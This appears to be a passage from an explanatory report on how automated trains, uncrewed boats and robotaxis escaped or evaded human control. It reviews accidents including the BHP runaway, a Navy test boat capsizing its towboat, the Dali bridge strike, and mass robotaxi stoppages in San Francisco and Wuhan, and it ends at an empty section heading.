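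At 4:38 am, the brakes released on most of the wagons while the driver was still 20 to 30 wagons from the middle of the train. The train started to roll about two minutes later. A maintenance gang sent to help had gone to the wrong train, on the neighbouring track, and set handbrakes there. BHP told investigators that even if the gang had gone to the right train, they would have arrived too late to secure it.

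The train also had an automatic protection system, which detected the movement and requested braking. Train controllers set a signal ahead to red to trigger the system again, and it made further requests when the train passed the signal and exceeded the speed limit. The brake controller received these requests, but it was already commanding full electronic braking, and the protection system had no way to empty the air pipe. The override therefore failed at the last step, when the train had to respond physically. Moving the handle might still have worked, but the only person who could have moved it was on the ground.

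The train reached 162 kilometres per hour, nearly three times the limit for a loaded train. Controllers told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to safety. They expected the protection system to stop the runaway, and then expected an uphill stretch of track to stop it. At 5:20 am they set the points at a crossover, a link between two parallel tracks, so that the train would derail there. It arrived six minutes later at 144 kilometres per hour, after running for about 91 kilometres. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and two kilometres of track, but injured nobody.

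BHP had received a warning 20 months earlier, in March 2017, when a driver reported a similar loss of communications at almost the same place. Staff tested the brakes the next day and learned from the supplier about the one-hour limit. BHP changed its instructions to drivers within about a week, but it did not add the hazard to its risk assessment or test whether drivers followed the new instructions.

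### What finally stopped the trains

| Accident | Where the override failed | What ended it | Main changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokohama | Nobody noticed in time | A buffer, after about 25 metres | Motors run only if a direction wire is live; the train reports the state of those wires; it brakes if it moves with both dead |
| Tasmania | Commands probably did not arrive, and the automatic fallback failed | Diversion into a dead-end siding, after about 21 kilometres | TasRail ended remote control, installed catch points and wrote emergency checklists |
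| Western Australia | Most of the brakes did not respond | Deliberate derailment at a crossover, after about 91 kilometres | Drivers complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab |

Equipment beside or in the track ended all three events without relying on the train's own systems. Such equipment is a last resort because it usually damages the train and may injure people.

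Catch points are among the simplest examples. They derail a vehicle that rolls out of a siding without permission, before it can reach the main line. Nobody has to notice the runaway or send a message. A few months before the Tasmanian accident, TasRail had identified them as a safeguard for sidings that slope towards a main line, but it had not yet assessed Railton. The runaway was moving at only 20 kilometres per hour after 200 metres, so a catch point at the end of the siding would probably have derailed it at about that speed beside a cement works, instead of at 47 kilometres per hour beside a public park. Catch points would not have helped BHP because its train ran away on the main line, where other trains need to pass at full speed.

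To divert a runaway train, controllers need points they can set in time and a place where a crash will do less harm. TasRail's staff had about 21 minutes after the driver's call, and BHP's controllers had about 40 after the first report. Nobody was on board either train. With passengers on board, a deliberate derailment at 144 kilometres per hour would probably have killed many of them, so controllers might have had no acceptable option.

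At Yokohama there was no time to divert the train and nowhere to send it. The one-metre buffer at Shin-Sugita would have had to be over six metres long to stop a train from 25 kilometres per hour as gently as from 10, because the energy rises with the square of the speed.

The changes in Yokohama are stronger than BHP's because they don't depend on anyone's memory. A broken direction wire should now keep the train from moving. BHP's form makes a missed step less likely, but a tired driver and a busy controller could still both miss one. Letting the protection system empty the air pipe would remove that weakness. But BHP told the ATSB that it had originally kept the two systems apart to manage other problems, including derailments, so the change would bring other risks.

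In Tasmania, trains resumed two days after the accident, with two-person crews and a locomotive at each end. TasRail (2022) reports that it has dealt with all six safety issues that the ATSB raised about it.

### How often it happens

These investigations explain how each train escaped control, but three accidents cannot show how often unattended trains do so. The Kanazawa Seaside Line had run without staff for about 25 years when its train reversed. If such accidents occur at random, one in 25 years is consistent with a true rate between one every four or five years and one every thousand years. Even that range may be misleading, since the line attracts attention only because of its accident. The Japan Transport Safety Board knew of no earlier case of an unattended train running backwards in this way.

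Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports an industry forecast that unattended metros will have over 3,400 kilometres of line by the end of the decade, but this does not show how safe they are. A serious metro accident is hard to hide, so the small number of well-known cases is some evidence that the accident rate is low. Calculating the rate properly would require the distance trains had run and the number of accidents, including incidents in which a train failed to respond but hurt nobody.

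Comparing that rate with the rate for metros with drivers would still be difficult. Community of Metros' *Research*, from a group of metro operators that compare their performance, identifies people entering the track area as the highest risk to passengers. Many unattended lines, including Yokohama's, have doors or gates along the platform edge, which keep people off the track whether or not a train has a driver. An unattended line could therefore be safer than an older line because of these barriers, even if its trains were no easier to stop.

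Driverless freight trains have had more reported accidents in recent years. The mining company Rio Tinto runs them in the same region as BHP's railway, and the press reported four accidents between September 2022 and May 2024, or about one every five months:

- In September 2022, 20 wagons at the rear of a driverless train derailed, according to Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*, a list of rail news.
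- In June 2023, about 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier, as *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* reports.
- In February 2024, an empty driverless train derailed at Dampier.
- In May 2024, a collision damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives.

None of these reports describes a train that failed to respond to a stop command. Derailments often result from faults in wheels or track, which a driver may not be able to prevent either. The May 2024 collision is closest to the Yokohama and Australian cases, but accounts of it conflict. Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024) gives the company's version, in which a driverless train ran into stationary wagons. *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia* gives the rail regulator's first account, in which a recovery train hit a stationary driverless train that had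 broken down.

Rio Tinto said nobody was nearby, but the union quoted in OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* said five people were working on equipment further down the line. The ATSB decided not to investigate, and Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported that the regulator's inquiry was still open, so there is no public reconstruction of this collision to compare with the three above.

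Trains with drivers also run into stationary ones. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) describes a BHP driver who had been sleeping badly and hit the back of another ore train at low speed in March 2024. ATSB's *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision* (2023) reports that a driver in Queensland could not slow an empty ore train before it struck parked wagons in 2019. These cases do not show whether trains are safer with or without drivers, because that comparison requires the distance each kind covers.

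Operators can count near misses as well as accidents. After its runaway, BHP examined 63 emergency brake events from the previous 17 months and found 14 in which the train had stood for more than an hour. In nine of the 14, the driver had not moved the handle to the emergency position. Six of those nine trains, including the one that ran away, had stopped where they could have rolled away. The locomotives' recorders had stored the handle's position, but BHP had not been using them to check whether drivers followed the instruction.

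## Accident reports: uncrewed boats and ships

The accident record is thinner at sea than on the railways, and consists mainly of a few collisions since 2024. Most involved boats about five metres long, and several happened during tests. The public evidence for the military cases is limited to short official statements, press reports with anonymous sources and a passage from a book. Nearly all large cargo ships still carry crews, so the best-documented case of a ship not responding to orders involved a crewed ship, the *Dali* in Baltimore, with 23 people aboard.

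### The boat that capsized its towboat

On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was testing small uncrewed boats at Channel Islands Harbor in southern California. Crewed boats towed them out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. One uncrewed boat lurched forward, overtook the boat towing it and swerved from side to side in front of it. The towing boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. The uncrewed boat, still attached to the tow rope, turned and sped towards him. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat pulled the man out about three minutes after the uncrewed boat lurched forward.

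This account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. Manson writes that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent the boat a message that disabled the lock keeping it out of autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object. The towline was presumably shorter, so the boat could not have satisfied the rule however it moved. The rule explains why the boat sped away but not why it came back towards the capsized towboat, which Manson calls unclear.

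Two other accounts differ slightly. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. A Reuters report in Taiwan News quotes an anonymous source who blamed human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software. Manson's version deserves the most weight on the command itself, because it is the most specific and the Navy's statement came within days, from a preliminary inquiry. None of the three accounts explains what switched autonomy mode on once the lock was off, and a software fault at that point would make them consistent.

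The captain could not take control of the boat he was towing, and he had no way to give its software an order. As with the runaway trains, something outside the machine ended the danger, in this case another captain who put his boat in the way.

Afterwards the boats were fitted with a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Both changes make a repeat less likely, and the display should help a towing captain notice danger early, but neither would let the captain stop a boat that had already started. Many small motorboats have a kill cord, which cuts the engine if the driver falls overboard. A similar cord along the towline would let the captain stop the towed boat without relying on radio or software.

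### Collisions with boats that stayed put

A few weeks later, during another Navy test off California, one uncrewed boat rode up over the bow of another that was stationary. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the moving boat as probably a GARC, a 16-foot model from BlackSea Technologies, which also built the boat in the June accident. The other boat, probably a Corsair built by Saronic, had stopped unexpectedly, and Navy staff were trying to diagnose a software problem when the GARC hit it. The GARC seemed to continue on its course. The video cannot show whether the GARC's software failed to detect the stationary boat, detected it too late or had no instruction to avoid it. The Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters.

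BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by then, but none of these reports gives the hours they spent at sea, so two accidents in two months do not establish an accident rate. Test teams also run unfinished boats, which normal users would not do.

In August 2024, an autonomous vessel being tested in Baltimore struck a rowing boat while the vessel's collision avoidance was disabled. Test teams may have good reason to turn a function off, such as to test one part of the software at a time, but a person then has to take over that function. In this case, someone needed to watch the water ahead and be able to stop the vessel at once. The rowers were poorly placed to help because rowers face away from the direction of travel.

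In the same month, a 45-foot motor cruiser ran over an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie. The boat belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was using it to sample toxic algae. Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns* reports that the research boat was "sitting in place as planned" and that staff checked on it remotely every 20 minutes. At 20 knots, a motor cruiser covers about 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so one could come into view and reach the boat between two checks. The research boat was broadcasting its position by AIS, the radio system ships use to identify themselves to each other, but the cruiser's operator was not monitoring it.

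The two vessels were still stuck together when they were towed ashore, according to NOAA's incident record (2024). *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the research boat, worth $186,000, was beyond repair. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the boat was hard to detect and that its operators did not monitor it properly. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes the gaps in American safety rules that the investigation exposed.

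Commercial uncrewed boats have had at least one serious collision too. *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), describes an accident at a wind farm 25 nautical miles off the English coast. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, a 22-metre vessel taking staff to a turbine collided with X18, a 4.6-metre uncrewed boat that was surveying the seabed. X18 sank. The larger vessel took in water but returned to port without help. MAIB has finished investigating but has not yet published the causes. It examined how visible the two vessels were to each other and how well they could communicate, among other things, so the final report may become the best evidence on how a commercial uncrewed boat behaves among working ships.

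In the Lake Erie case, an order to stop would have achieved nothing because the boat was already stationary. Its operators needed to notice the cruiser and then move the boat or warn the cruiser's crew.

### Why stopping is a weaker fallback at sea

A car that loses its link can stop and stay there, but a boat that cuts its engine drifts. In a one-knot current it travels nearly two kilometres in an hour. Anchoring helps only in shallow enough water, and a boat at anchor can still be in the way. Large ships may also need several kilometres to stop, as calculated earlier.

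Help is also further away at sea. The police officer in Austin soon reached the stopped taxi and could drive it away himself. A boat at 25 knots would take an hour to reach a stopped vessel at the wind farm where X18 sank, and the crew would then have to climb aboard while the vessel moved in the water, possibly in rough conditions. Many small uncrewed boats have no room for a person and no steering wheel.

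Beyond the range of coastal radio and phone masts, uncrewed boats usually rely on satellite links, and a whole fleet may use the same network. In August 2025, a global outage of SpaceX's Starlink network left two dozen uncrewed Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to internal documents that Reuters describes in MarineLink (2026). Starlink problems disrupted several Navy tests, including this one. The August outage was a common-cause failure, so a second satellite terminal on every boat would not have helped if it had also used Starlink.

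Starlink could also cause trouble without a complete outage. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes a statement that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". This suggests that a connection good enough for one boat may not be good enough for many at once, a problem that a test with a single boat would not reveal.

Nobody reported a collision during the outage. The boats were small and drifted for an hour in a test area off California, so the risk was low. An hour's drift in the Strait of Dover, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, would be much more dangerous.

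### What commercial vessels do when the link fails

Designers have a few options for a vessel that loses contact with its operator.

| Response | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine and drift | Open water with light wind and little traffic | The vessel drifts ashore or into a shipping lane |
| Hold position under power | Anywhere with room, while fuel or battery lasts | Other vessels may run into it |
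| Continue along the planned route | Short outages on an empty route | Collision, unless the software can detect and avoid obstacles |
| Hand control to someone aboard | Vessels with a crew | The vessel moves without control until that person is ready |

Small survey boats can use any of the first three, while larger commercial vessels mostly depend on the last. *Coast Guard* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that commercial uses of autonomous ships were still narrow. It cited the International Maritime Organization's position that every autonomous ship should have a person in control or able to take control.

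*Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025), written for the Dutch waterways authority, is the most detailed study of what happens when a remotely steered vessel loses its link to shore. It covers cargo vessels on Dutch rivers and canals that are steered by a person in a shore centre, while a smaller crew remains aboard and may leave the wheelhouse empty. Schipper and Hijdra conclude that if the link failed completely, the vessel would be "not under command", the maritime term for one that cannot manoeuvre out of others' way. It would probably still be moving forward under power, and perhaps turning.

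By one estimate, the boatmaster, the person in charge on board, would need at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and take over. At 15 kilometres per hour, a vessel covers 750 metres in that time. If it kept turning at 10 degrees a minute, it would end up about 190 metres to one side of its original line. On most rivers, that would put it in the bank or in the path of oncoming traffic.

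Schipper and Hijdra therefore want the vessel to switch automatically to a mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track for those three minutes. The autopilots now used on rivers cannot do this, because they can follow a set line but cannot detect and avoid other vessels or bridges. Until a better system exists, Schipper and Hijdra want a competent person in the wheelhouse throughout, which removes much of the saving expected from remote control.

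Contrary to the usual advice on overrides, they recommend giving the wheelhouse, but not the operator ashore, an emergency button that ends remote control at once. If the operator pressed such a button while the wheelhouse was empty, nobody would be steering. An operator who wants to hand over in an emergency has to keep steering until somebody on board takes control.

Schipper and Hijdra also describe how to make a total loss of connection less likely. A system they observed had three independent data channels, with at least two available at any time. They recommend that any two channels together carry everything the operator needs, and that any one be able to carry the essentials for a short time. These are position, speed, rate of turn, radar, and the engine and rudder controls. If only one channel is left, remote steering should end while there is still time for an orderly handover. They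 also want providers to check coverage along each waterway before using it.

Schipper and Hijdra based these conclusions on task analysis, observation, expert opinion and operating data from one supplier, whose planned handovers between ship and shore went smoothly. They did not test what happens when the link is cut on a moving vessel. Their three-minute figure is an assumption and might be too short for a sleeping boatmaster. The findings apply only partly to the open sea, where a ship usually has more room but may have no crew to send to the wheelhouse.

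Some losses would have happened even with a perfect link. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a case from a confidential reporting scheme for seafarers, in which an uncrewed survey boat capsized after its company extended the mission despite known weather risks. The operations team understood that the boat would exceed its limits, but the commercial team did not. The override failed at the second step, the decision to act. A crew aboard would have had a strong personal reason to turn back.

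### The *Dali*: orders without power

On 26 March 2024, the 984-foot container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes later. Six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. The ship carried a crew and two pilots, so the accident shows how much people on board can do when the machinery does not respond.

NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first blackout to one signal wire. Someone had fitted the wire's label over the collar at its end, which kept the wire from going fully into its connector. When the wire lost contact, a breaker opened and cut the low-voltage supply to the lights, the steering pumps and the pump that cooled the main engine. The engine then shut down automatically because its cooling water pressure had dropped. That shutdown protects the engine from damage,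 but here it left the ship without propulsion close to a bridge.

The crew restored the low-voltage supply by closing the breakers by hand. The ship soon blacked out again because the generators ran short of fuel. The crew had been feeding them fuel with a pump meant for flushing pipes, and that pump did not restart by itself after the first blackout. The same arrangement had caused a blackout in port the day before.

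Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reports that the pilots and the bridge team tried to change the ship's course and the crew tried to drop anchor, but the bow struck a pier at about 6.5 knots. The NTSB found that their actions were ineffective because the ship lost propulsion so close to the bridge. They noticed the danger, decided what to do and gave the orders promptly, but the ship could not respond.

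The crew had to close the breakers by hand because the controls were set to manual, and the first blackout lasted 58 seconds. The automatic setting would have ended it in about 10 seconds, and an uncrewed ship would have needed that setting from the start. But automatic breakers would not have prevented either blackout, and an uncrewed ship would have had nobody aboard to deal with a fault that the designers had not foreseen. The accident therefore does not show that a crew makes no difference, or that an uncrewed ship would have done worse.

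The most effective action happened on shore. About a minute after the first loss of power, a pilot asked a dispatcher to have the bridge closed. Police officers were already at both ends to direct traffic around maintenance work, and they stopped cars immediately. The bridge was clear of traffic about 48 seconds before the impact. It had no automatic warning system for drivers, so without the roadworks there might have been nobody there to stop them.

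Nobody warned the seven workers and the inspector on the bridge. The NTSB found that if someone had told them when the police got the order to stop traffic, they might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that did not collapse. A remote operator who loses control of an uncrewed ship also needs a way to warn people in its path directly, without relying on the control link that has just failed.

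## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

The loose wire on the *Dali* disabled a single ship. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, work in fleets that share software and remote staff, so one event can stop many of them at once. A power cut did this in San Francisco in December 2025. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 cars halted on the same evening in March 2026, and five months later nobody had published an official explanation.

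### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at the peak and that Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

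Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice before it went. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and it believes they worked well in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

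The California Assembly Committee on Transportation counts 1,593 times that a Waymo stopped for two minutes or more, a total of at least 53 hours. Some of those cars may have been stuck in ordinary congestion, and one car may account for several stops, so it would be wrong to conclude from this count that about one in five of the 7,000 crossings failed.

Dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. That wait was probably avoidable. Even at ten minutes per call, all 31 would have taken just over five hours of work, which three people could have finished within two hours. A few staff who answered only emergency services would have kept those calls out of any general backlog. California has since required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

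Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo's account does not mention this call or the dispatcher's wait. Waymo said it paused the service as the outage went on and officials urged people to keep off the roads. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The service workers' union SEIU, which sponsored a California bill on remote staffing, wrote that stopped cars had blocked fire engines and ambulances, but gave no count.

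Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless links. Remote staff might have sent advice that the cars rejected as unsafe. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they outnumbered the staff. Waymo's account at least partly supports the third cause, and does not rule out that some cars rejected advice. The order to pull over could not have worked if every wireless link had been down.

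Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is blocking car B, responding to B doesn't help until someone moves A, even if B's request for help came first. A company that treats each car as a separate case can therefore respond to requests in an order that doesn't free any cars.

Smith also objects to what counts as a Level 4 vehicle, one that needs no person on standby. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for a remote worker, arguably belongs in Level 3. He has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere would no longer qualify.

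Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, argued that after the cars had handled a blackout this badly, regulators should demand proof that they could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for a major failure. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could bring down the phone network along with the power. The cars would then need more help but be less able to reach anyone.

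Waymo was slow to plan for a problem that others had described. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that covered lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and obstructed roads. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended this kind of planning.

After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and continue training police and fire crews, having already trained more than 25,000 people. The software change should reduce delays because cars will ask remote staff for confirmation less often, but it also removes a check on the cars' decisions. This adds little risk of collision if staff nearly always told the car to go ahead, but more if they often stopped it from making a mistake.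 Waymo has not published how often a confirmation request changed what the car did.

### How 70 people fall behind

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, but the Assembly committee points out that it is unclear how many of those cars are running at once. Waymo has not published how many agents were working during the blackout or how many requests reached them, so the demand in the following example is invented.

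Suppose each request takes a remote worker one minute, so 70 workers can answer 70 requests a minute. If 20 requests arrive each minute, fewer than a third of the staff are busy and no car waits. If 100 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait about 13 minutes. When demand falls back to 20 a minute, the staff need 18 minutes to clear the queue.

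The table shows how four remedies would change this result. It assumes that the surge lasts 30 minutes.

| Remedy | Number it changes | Cars waiting after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 900 |
| The software asks half as often | Requests fall from 100 to 50 a minute | 0 |
| 40 more staff | Answers rise from 70 to 110 a minute | 0 |
| The company suspends service after 10 minutes | Requests fall to 20 a minute from then on | 0, after a peak of 300 |
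| Cars pull out of traffic by themselves while they wait | Share of waiting cars that block a lane falls to one in five | 900, of which 180 block a lane |

Extra staff help only if they are at their desks when the surge begins. The one-to-five staffing ratio in the original California bill would require 600 people for 3,000 cars. At 20 requests a minute, about 97% of them would be idle at any given moment, and the experiments on supervisors suggest that idle people do not stay alert. The committee recommended dropping the ratio. Training other employees to join the remote team in an emergency would be cheaper, but they would have to get to a workstation quickly.

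Suspending the service takes little equipment or staff, but somebody has to decide to do it while the problem still looks manageable. In the example, the queue clears in six minutes if the decision comes after 10 minutes, but takes 18 minutes to clear if it comes after 30. Waymo has not said how long the backlog had been growing when it paused its service in San Francisco. Suspension also strands passengers, and the cars still need somewhere to park.

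Demand would fall below 100 requests a minute, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With 1,000 cars that each drive for ten minutes between requests, the queue would level off at about 230 cars, each waiting a little over three minutes. But if each request took two minutes to handle instead of one, about 580 cars would be waiting, for nearly 17 minutes each. A remote worker probably does need longer to judge a jammed junction than an empty one, so congestion would lengthen the queue by making requests slower to handle as well as more frequent.

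### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, police in Wuhan began to receive reports of driverless taxis blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said that at least 100 were affected. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. One possible explanation for the stoppage is that the cars could not reach Apollo Go's staff, in which case better staffing would not have helped.

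*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes what happened to one passenger, Lu Guanggu, when his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

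Other passengers had mixed results with the SOS button. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger whose car stopped just after a turn. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, was told there was a network fault and got out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button several times and the system hung up each time. That passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

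In all three cases the passenger noticed the problem and tried to do something about it, but had trouble reaching somebody who could move the car. Lu's car could evidently still drive. It had stopped itself, as its designers presumably intended when something went wrong, but a lane of an elevated ring road is a dangerous place to stop. In the terms used earlier, it had reached a minimal risk condition but not a safe state.

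### The missing explanation

The police statement described the cause as a suspected system failure, a preliminary and very broad judgement. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating and would publish their findings. In late July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily found that Baidu had still not done so by 5 September.

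Many accounts nevertheless blame a failure of Baidu's cloud computers, the central systems the cars communicate with. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, repeated this in August without naming an official source. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites industry analysts who more cautiously suggested either abnormal cloud communication or weaknesses in the cars' algorithms. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together pointed to a broken link with Baidu's systems more than to a fault in the driving software.

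The cloud explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits the messages passengers got from the cars and from customer service agents. But a faulty software update sent to every car could also stop them all at once, and an agent on a busy phone line might well call that a network fault. Lu's car eventually received help, so its link either came back or had never failed completely.

If the link did fail, most of the remedies in the table would have been useless. Adding remote workers would not have helped if the cars' requests never reached them, and the company could not have ordered its cars to park if they could not receive the order. Only the last remedy, a car that can get out of traffic by itself, would still have worked.

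China has moved in that direction. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes a mandatory national standard whose drafting finished in June. The standard allows remote assistance, but a car may not depend on it for driving and must bring itself to a controlled stop if the connection or the remote help fails. The Wuhan cars did stop, so they may already have met such a requirement. The rule would make a difference mainly if inspectors also checked where a car stops, the same gap Smith wants to close in the American definition.

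### The permit freeze

Chinese regulators responded by restricting the whole industry. In April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxi projects and told them to carry out safety reviews, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The authorities also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which companies needed to add cars to their fleets, start test projects or move into other cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether.

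The freeze did not stop growth entirely. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, added hundreds of cars between January and late May. Some of those cars may have entered service before April or under permits the companies already held.

The review ended in late June, and by late July some cities were issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October, Xpeng announced it had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Baidu's cars returned to three Wuhan districts in August, mostly on simpler roads away from the centre, though users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

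That month Baidu also changed the risk notice that passengers accept when they order a ride. It now lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks, but includes no account of what happened in March.

Regulators may know more than they have published, but unless they share it, a company in another country cannot check whether its own cars have the same weakness. After the Yokohama accident, by contrast, investigators published enough detail for any metro operator to check its own trains.

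### What fleet records could show

Fleet records can show whether machines tend to fail together, as well as how often they fail. Suppose a city's robotaxis make ten long unplanned stops on an ordinary day, or 3,640 in 364 days, and then 1,593 on the day of a blackout. That day would account for 30% of the year's stops. An annual average of about 14 a day would hide this, and a detailed investigation of any one of the 1,593 stops might find nothing worse than a car waiting for an answer.

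Reports from the public are a poor substitute for a company's own logs, which would include the stops that nobody saw. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority wrote to state regulators about emergency calls concerning stopped driverless cars, some of which had blocked a lane for a few minutes and others for hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night, when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think to dial 911 for a stationary car.

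The public has a count of the stops in San Francisco, but Waymo has not published how many of its cars were on the road that day, how long requests waited or how many of the stopped cars stood in a traffic lane. With those figures, an outside engineer could rerun the queue example with real instead of invented demand and calculate how many staff, or how early a suspension, would have prevented the backlog. For Wuhan, even the number of cars is one traffic officer's estimate.

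California's new regulations require companies to report immobilisations, failures of the driving system and total distance driven. Anyone could use these figures to calculate stops per mile and see which days stand out. The regulations do not require companies to report response times, a requirement the bill in the legislature would have added. Without response times, it is hard to tell whether a stop lasted an hour because a tyre burst or because nobody answered.

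### Stopped cars and crashed cars

Waymo's crash record is much better than its performance on 20 December. The company reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The Assembly committee puts the totals for the whole American industry at 218 injury crashes and two deaths since federal reporting began in 2021. Seven of the injury crashes were serious and 183 were minor.

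Waymo makes these comparisons itself, and the results depend on which human drivers it chooses to compare its cars with. Even if the comparisons are sound, they do not measure the risk from stoppages. If a robotaxi blocks a street and delays an ambulance, any resulting harm to the patient does not appear in crash counts. Stoppages may even improve the crash figures, since a stationary car is unlikely to injure anyone unless somebody drives into it.

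The two risks also grow differently as fleets get larger. Doubling the number of cars, if they drive equally safely, roughly doubles both the crashes they have and the human drivers' crashes they prevent. A backlog, however, grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In the example with 70 staff, a fleet that sends 60 requests a minute during a blackout causes no backlog, while a fleet twice that size leaves 50 requests unanswered every minute. Waymo's crash record therefore supports letting its cars drive on an ordinary day, but it is a poor guide to whether they should stay on the road during a blackout.

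Comparing the two risks would require an estimate of the harm the delays caused, and nobody has published how many minutes ambulances and fire engines lost in San Francisco that night. The city could probably work it out, because dispatch systems normally log when each crew sets off and arrives, and Waymo knows where its cars were stopped.

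## Driverless cars and trucks that did not follow roadside orders

A robotaxi that keeps going after someone has told it to stop can hit people, a more serious danger than a stalled one getting in their way. The order may be a row of cones, a sign, a siren or a police officer's raised palm, and it reaches the software only through the car's sensors. During 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

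### How a car interprets cones, signs and sirens

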